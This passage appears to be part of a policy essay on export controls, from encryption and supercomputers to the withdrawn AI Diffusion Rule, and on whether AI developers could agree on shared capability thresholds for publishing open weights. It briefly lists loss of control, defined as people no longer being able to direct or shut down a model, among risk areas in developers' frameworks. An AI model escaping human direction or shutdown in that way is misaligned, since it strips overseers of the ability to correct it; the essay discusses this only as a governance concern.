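The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced most of the 1979 Act. Congress accepted part of the exporters' argument in the new Act's policy statement, which appears in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. According to the statement, unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are "generally" less effective, and controls that several countries share are the most effective. Congress limited unilateral controls to protecting specific American interests, but the government still has broad discretion to impose them.

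The U.S. Code also requires the government to have a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable and plentiful enough to defeat a control, including "a mechanism to address that disparity". Congress did not specify the mechanism. In 1979 it had required the government to drop the licence requirement unless the president intervened, so an exporter who proves availability today can be less sure of the result.

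Part 768 was still in force in June 2026. It still cites the 1979 Act and gives a role to CoCom, which dissolved in 1994, so officials probably don't use it much.

### Encryption

The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2009) lists encryption and high-performance computers among the most controversial exports. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the 40-bit export version of Netscape's browser in eight days.

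President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996. The move would have let exporters use the foreign availability test, but the same order, reproduced in the U.S. Code, made the test inapplicable to encryption. Clinton reasoned that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government couldn't argue about those products in public without exposing secrets. The Commerce Secretary could consider foreign products but didn't have to.

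Exporters took their case to Congress and the public instead, using surveys of foreign encryption products. The best known, led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University, appeared in June 1999. It counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them, about a fifth, used strong methods and were known to be good substitutes for what American firms wanted to export. That was still plenty for anyone who wanted strong encryption. An earlier study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had found that some foreign products gave less protection than they advertised.

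The government relaxed the controls in stages. At the end of 1996 it let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys, and in 1998 it largely dropped that condition. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. It also let programmers publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

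The surveys helped, but the government was under other pressure too. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges found that the controls on source code violated free speech, and many members of Congress supported bills to end the controls. It is hard to say how long the government would have kept the controls if foreign products had been its only problem.

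It is also unclear what the controls achieved in the meantime. PGP, a free American program for encrypting email, had spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, so a careful criminal or a foreign ministry could get strong encryption without much trouble. Most other people used whatever came with their browser. The controls therefore mainly affected people who weren't trying to evade anyone, as one would expect if only determined users switch. They also did lasting damage, because many websites kept supporting the weak export-grade methods, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit them against ordinary users, including Americans.

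### High-performance computers

Fast computers help design nuclear weapons and break codes. The American government measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export computers above a limit that depended on the destination. The limits below applied to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
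|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Officials raised it mostly to keep up with ordinary computers. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to fall under the export restrictions.

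Congress's auditors reviewed the 1995 decision in 1998 and found that a Stanford University study behind it had too little evidence for its conclusion that the spread of such computers was becoming impossible to control. American companies' subsidiaries dominated sales abroad and had to follow American rules, while the machines that Russia, China and India built seemed limited. So the competitor that would have made one American company's restraint pointless was often another American company, which the same government could also have restrained.

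A better argument for giving up the limit was that buyers could link many slower machines together. In December 2000 the auditors concluded that this made controls on the speed of single machines ineffective. A limit on the capability of each item fails when buyers can combine items below it, and attackers can combine open-weight models in much the same way.

Raising the limit also made the next increase easier to justify, because officials could later cite the machines sold under the new limit as evidence that such machines were widely available. A government that counts its own exports as evidence of availability is partly measuring the effects of its earlier decisions. The increases may still have been justified, because chips were getting faster anyway.

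### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. The rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

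It applied to closed models whose training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, or "operations". Published weights were exempt because American export regulations don't cover published technology. Closed models were exempt too if they were less powerful than the strongest published one, even above 10²⁶ operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The lower limit for control was therefore

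max(10²⁶, operations used to train the largest published model).

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the limit "float upwards" with open-weight models. Meta had reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so an open-weight developer would have needed roughly 2.6 times as many to raise the limit. If one had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have been exempt from the control.

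Under this rule, one developer's restraint would have had a legal effect. Meta could have kept the control on its competitors' closed weights in place by withholding such a model, at least until another developer published one as large. Oddly, a company that needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to a foreign data centre could apparently have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

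The formula was much faster than the old test because it required no assessment, only the amount of computing power used to train the largest published model. But that number is a poor measure of comparable quality. The filtered and unfiltered versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro presumably took similar amounts of training, yet one was better at hacking than the other, by Moonshot's figures. The formula could also have freed a closed model from export controls even if that model could provide a great deal of information about viruses and the published one could provide none.

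The control never took effect in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not think that any existing model met its conditions, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited burdens on companies and offence to dozens of friendly countries. It did not mention open weights, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the floating limit was a bad idea.

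BIS promised a replacement but has apparently not issued another general control on model weights. In July 2025, the White House's *AI Action Plan* called the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer".

The administration has since used export controls against particular models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all its customers after the government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). The department had reviewed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands and worked with Anthropic on a national security review (Fox Business, *Trump administration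 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days into the order. An exporter could have cited it as a foreign substitute, but the claim would probably have failed on quality, because GLM-5.2 was far behind even the earlier Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits.

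### What a firm can take from this history

A company that says a rival will publish anyway is like an exporter claiming foreign availability, whose word Congress refused to accept without other evidence. To meet the same standard, the company would have to name the rival's model, show that people can already get it, and compare the two models on the ability that makes its own dangerous. Ideally, someone with no stake in the release would then try to disprove the claim, as the Defense Department did.

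The override suggests that when the claim is true, a firm could withhold its model for a fixed period, ask its rivals to do the same, and publish if they refused. This would limit what the firm loses through restraint without assuming that restraint is hopeless. Eighteen months would be far too long, since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by a few months, but two or three months might be enough to learn whether any rival will also wait.

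Machine tools and model weights differ in how much of the demand one foreign source can meet. If an army needs 1,000 machine tools and a foreign factory can make only 300, the other 700 are still worth withholding. But one published copy of a model's weights can supply everyone with the hardware or a host, so once a truly comparable model is out, the case for withholding another is weaker than it was for machine tools. Until then, the case for waiting is stronger, because a developer can't take its weights back, whereas BIS can reimpose a control if the foreign supply ends.

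Export controls also had a narrower purpose. They could succeed by keeping a machine from the Soviet military, even if universities across Western Europe owned one. A developer that worries about criminals or terrorists has to keep the weights from people it can't identify, some of whom live in its own country.

Governments also have much more power than firms. An American control bound every American company, so only foreign suppliers could undermine it, whereas a threshold at Meta doesn't bind Amazon or Nvidia. A president could offer another government trade or military help in return for cooperation. Governments can also cut off supply at home, as China might with the export controls it drafted in October 2026. Meta can only try to persuade its rivals, and asking them to withhold a product together would raise questions of competition law.

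## Agreements on shared release thresholds

If only one firm withholds a model, it may delay attackers by just a few months, because they can use comparable weights from the least restrained developer. The delay could last much longer if every capable developer kept to the same limit. American, Chinese and European developers have signed several joint safety commitments since 2024, but none sets a common level of danger above which they must withhold weights.

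### What developers have promised together

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Each company chooses its own thresholds. The only promise about weights is to protect unreleased ones from theft.

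The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed Chinese body, organised a separate set of AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed in December 2024. These mostly cover good practice, such as having a safety team and testing models before release.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them either way. Signatories with the most capable models decide what level of risk is acceptable and hold back a model that exceeds it. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because they can hardly monitor the weights afterward. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the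 Act.

The newest commitment is the Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state or company can manage the risks alone. The Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has one clause on open weights, in which developers "acknowledge the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards" and the importance of preserving the benefits of openness. They also promise to be able to shut down models within their control, which excludes copies that others have downloaded.

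| Commitment | Who signed | Main terms | Threshold for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) | 20 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI and Z.ai | Publish a safety framework; don't develop or deploy a model whose risk stays above the company's own thresholds | None in common |
| AI Safety Commitments (China, December 2024) | 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai | Set up safety teams, test models, secure data and infrastructure, be more open about safety | None |
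| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others; xAI signed only the safety chapter; Meta refused; no major Chinese developer was on the first list | Assess severe risks, define acceptable levels, hold back models that exceed them | None in common |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and a few others, with six to nine governments | Build a common framework for evaluation, share alerts, support outside testing where appropriate | None |

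Sources differ on who signed the Paris declaration. Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

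Six of the dozen developers that could plausibly publish leading open weights signed at Seoul: Amazon, Meta, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and Z.ai. Only Mistral signed in Paris. DeepSeek and Meta have not both signed any document in the table. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments, so a company can evidently accept both, at least while neither requires much of it.

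Signatories have also kept their promises unevenly. The Frontier Model Forum counts more than a dozen companies that published frameworks after signing at Seoul, which suggests that several of the 20 signatories did not. By mid-2025 Mistral had published rules for moderating what users type but no plan for testing for dangerous capabilities, according to Özcan and colleagues. Meta published a framework but then released its Llama 4 weights without a public assessment under it. The Seoul commitments carry no penalty for companies that fail to keep them.

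### The framework behind DeepSeek's red lines

DeepSeek took its red lines from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The first version, from July 2025, distinguished yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, from red lines, which no model should cross. The Shanghai laboratory tested leading models against that version and found that none had crossed a red line, but models have become far more capable since.

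Version 2.0, as DeepSeek uses it, has five red lines across four areas of risk. 观察者网 reports that each line depends on the setting, the source of the threat and the enabling capability. For example, a model that can break into a power company's control systems may stay below the line if only vetted engineers can use it on a sealed network, because the setting and the threat source are mild. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model anywhere, so the setting and the threat source are as bad as they can be, and only the model's capability can keep it below the line.

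American frameworks have similar implications. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically use two thresholds in sequence. They first ask whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, they ask whether safeguards reduce the risk enough to deploy it. Anyone who downloads open weights can remove most safeguards, so a model that crosses the first threshold will usually fail the second unless the developer removes the ability itself. A common threshold for open weights could therefore be a limit on capability, and developers wouldn't have to agree on filters, monitoring or acceptable customers, the areas where closed services differ most.

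They would have to agree on which capabilities to limit.

| Risk area | DeepSeek's policy | Forum members' frameworks | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Yes | Common | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Common | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Common | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Less common | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Common, usually as autonomous behaviour | Yes |

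Manipulation looks like a poor choice for a first shared threshold. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, while Google added harmful manipulation to its own later that year. American and Chinese officials would also struggle to agree on when political persuasion becomes harmful. Loss of control worries both sides, but developers measure it differently. Some test whether a model can automate AI research, while DeepSeek defines it by whether people can still direct the model and shut it down.

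The remaining candidates for a shared threshold are cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability fairly well, but a developer that limits it may weaken the model at programming, and governments want hacking tools for themselves. Developers would give up less by limiting biological capabilities, and both the United States and China belong to the treaty that bans biological weapons. But there are fewer tests for these capabilities, and models that are already public may have passed any sensible limit. An agreement on biology would probably be easier to reach than one on hacking, but harder to verify.

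### What the United States and China have agreed

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Within a week, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

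Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House hasn't defined what counts as an incident. EconoTimes reports in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, as of mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the US-China incident channel or what would follow an alert. Even a well-run channel would deal with harm after something had gone wrong, and wouldn't limit what developers publish.

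Bessent came closer to the subject of release on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials who test models in similar ways would find it easier to agree on a release threshold later. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules and Xi called for coordination on safety.

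Trump and Xi did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Bessent announced the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that he called Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers were using them. He concluded that American laboratories had to stay ahead, rather than that Chinese releases should be limited.

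### Whether China would stop its developers from publishing

The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Xi's July speech backed both openness and control. Its phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 plan, which predates today's language models. Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control.

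Webster doubts that the Chinese government fears dissidents with open models, because it already monitors how people in China get online and reach an audience. He thinks attacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change its mind. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that China might find the most advanced models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". If that happened, China would want a limit for its own protection, and an agreement would depend less on whether it trusted the United States.

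The government took a step in that direction on 16 October, when two ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export China would ban or restrict. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware or makes it harder to detect, and would restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. The draft was still open for comment nine days later. Some exporters already have to register in advance while they wait for the final list, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

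It is unclear whether China's draft controls on AI technologies would cover published weights. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft separates transferring a technology from providing access to a service, and leaves some services outside its rules on large models. Anyone who downloads weights receives the technology itself, so a published model looks more exposed to control under that distinction than an online chatbot. American export rules, by contrast, exempt published technology.

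However, the proposed ban on exporting the core technology of large models applies to models trained on key sensitive national data, which presumably excludes ordinary commercial models. A general-purpose model that can write malware may not count as malware technology either, although a version fine-tuned to write it probably would.

The restriction on finding vulnerabilities could matter more, because almost every strong programming model can find flaws in software. If officials applied the restriction to all such models, most flagship releases would need a licence, and China would in effect set a release threshold case by case. If they applied it only to specialised products, it might cover a hacking framework like ARTEX but not Kimi or GLM. Either way, the controls would come too late for GLM-5.3, whose weights were already public.

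### How many developers would have to agree

Five developers who each independently have a 95 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement for a year will all keep it 77 per cent of the time. With the looser count of twelve, the chance is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54,

or 54 per cent. Governments could improve those odds. Seven of the twelve are Chinese, four American and one French. If the three governments each had a 95 per cent chance of keeping their own developers in line, the agreement would survive the year with a probability of 86 per cent. But the Trump administration leaves the choice to developers, so it makes more sense to count the American companies separately. With two governments and four companies, the figure is 74 per cent.

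OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also have to join. They would give up little by promising not to publish their weights, so their signatures should be the easiest to get.

The number of capable developers will probably grow. Suppose a model at the agreed limit costs $300 million to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. After three years it would cost about $11 million, which hundreds of organisations that never signed could afford. An agreement can therefore only postpone the release of a given capability.

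Signatories could also make distribution harder for newcomers who refuse to join. Hugging Face, which signed the Paris Call, might decline to host weights above the limit unless a recognised tester had approved them. A newcomer could use a file-sharing network instead, as people did with the first Llama, and a Chinese newcomer could use ModelScope. The attackers who most worry governments would probably look for the weights there, although most casual users would not.

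### Tests that both sides could accept

The British and American institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together, which shows that friendly governments can agree on a method. Working with a Chinese institute would be harder, because neither side would want to hand over its best hacking or virology questions. Those questions would reveal what that side can test, and a developer might train on them.

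An American and a Chinese institute may be able to agree on a release threshold without sharing their test questions. Each could run its own private tests on the same published model. They could then agree that no signatory will publish a model better at building exploits than, say, GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. Each institute would compare new models with that reference on its own tests. An open-weight reference suits a fixed limit because it remains available, whereas the owner of a closed model can retire or change it.

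The two institutes would still get different results by chance. If they use separate sets of n tasks and a model's true success rate is 50 per cent, the typical gap between their scores is about

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n).

If two models are each tested on 40 tasks and pass about half, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 11 percentage points, which is more than the effect Moonshot reported from filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro. With 1,000 tasks each, it falls to about 2 points. An agreement based on small tests would need a wide margin of error, or honest developers would soon accuse one another of cheating.

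Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to act by itself. A model might pass the tests with a simple harness but fail them with ARTEX. Testers would therefore have to use the best harness that attackers can get and repeat the tests when a better one appears. The weights may already be public by then, which is another reason for a margin.

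### What outsiders can check

A promise to withhold weights is unusually easy to monitor because a developer can't secretly publish a model to the whole world. By contrast, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles in 1972, each used satellites to look for launchers the other might hide. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek says it publishes weights partly to allow outside inspection. The same openness would let a rival government measure whether a release broke the agreed limit.

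Nobody can undo a release of open weights, so to prevent a breach of an agreement, outsiders would have to know what a developer does before publication, and most of that is private. They can't see which tests the developer ran, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, or whether it held back a model for safety or for profit. Özcan and colleagues conclude that even where safety frameworks exist, there is no way to verify that developers follow them or that the frameworks work.

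An outside test before release would help. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model, and the assessment appeared on 25 November, according to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), a Chinese news report. If "0813" in the model's name stands for 13 August, the results came out more than three months later, too late to check the release. Concordia AI also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek cites, so a foreign government might prefer a tester more independent of DeepSeek and the red lines.

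American and Chinese developers won't send unreleased weights to each other's countries for testing. Each developer could instead have its model tested by an institute in its own country, which would share only the result. The developer could also give the other side a hash of the tested weights, a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. After the release, anyone could calculate the hash of the published weights and check that it matches. This would catch a developer that released a different model from the one tested, but not an institute that tested the model poorly or lied about the score.

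Foreign testers would eventually detect a false claim about a released model, because they could run the published weights themselves. Distrust between the two governments is therefore less of an obstacle here than in an agreement about what developers train in private, but it is still a serious obstacle to starting. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned in September against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance", and a verified limit on releases is close to what he warned against.

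### Making a breach costly

Suppose publishing a model above the limit would bring a developer $50 million in new business, and the developer has a one in four chance of being punished. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million for the developer to expect a loss. The Seoul and Paris texts include no penalties. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model in the EU, but a company with no European sales has little to lose, and a restriction can't remove copies that people already have.

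Other developers could retaliate by publishing their own models, but any model more capable than the one already released would add to the danger.

The Chinese government could easily punish a Chinese developer if it wanted to. The United States would need something to offer or withhold, most obviously access to chips. But it kept chip controls out of the talks, and on 16 November it tightened them again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. China gains nothing from restraint if the restrictions apply anyway. According to AsiaOne, Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy, so chips may be losing their value as a bargaining tool.

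### Competition law

Competitors who jointly agree not to offer a product may be breaking the law, even if they mean well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court rejected that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who agreed among themselves to withhold weights, and who also sold access to closed models, could expect a court to reject a safety defence on similar grounds.

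European regulators have been more open to agreements with wider benefits. In 1999 the Commission allowed most of Europe's washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient machines, partly because everyone would benefit from lower pollution. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A joint limit on dangerous capabilities looks more like the washing-machine agreement, though an agreement not to exceed some standard of safety would resemble the carmakers' agreement.

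Competition law makes it hard for developers to reach a secret or hasty deal on a release threshold, but it leaves room for a public one with government support. The riskiest method is a private conversation in which one firm offers to hold back its model if a rival does the same. It is safer for an independent body to publish a threshold that any developer can adopt, and for each developer to decide alone, without discussing prices or release dates. American companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object. The president can sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence, which give participants a legal defence against antitrust claims.

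### Whether thresholds would protect closed developers

Hall reports that Ion Stoica, the Berkeley computer scientist who doubts that limits on American developers would work, also questions leaving the most powerful AI systems to a few companies. A limit on open weights would cost OpenAI and Anthropic almost nothing and would hold back the developers who undercut their prices. Both companies signed the Paris Call, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American proposal for such a limit was meant to protect American sales.

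One reply is that a narrow limit leaves open developers plenty of room to compete. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model still came close to the best closed models on general tests. But that filter removed only a small part of the model's hacking skill. If closed models keep improving while open ones are held to a fixed limit, open developers may eventually have to remove so much hacking skill that their models also get worse at ordinary programming. Open models would then fall further behind in the work that brings in the most customers.

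Defenders could lose as well. Foerster told Hall that some closed developers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Those academics, and companies like Hugging Face that can't send sensitive logs to someone else's computers, may only be able to use open models.

An agreement could answer part of this objection by placing duties on closed developers too. A company that sells a model above the limit could have to offer it to verified researchers and defenders at a reasonable price, and submit it to the same tests. The limit could also expire after perhaps a year unless an independent tester found that models above it were still dangerous to publish. Open developers would then know how long they were giving up business that closed developers couldn't count on keeping. If closed developers refused these terms, open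 developers would have good reason not to sign.
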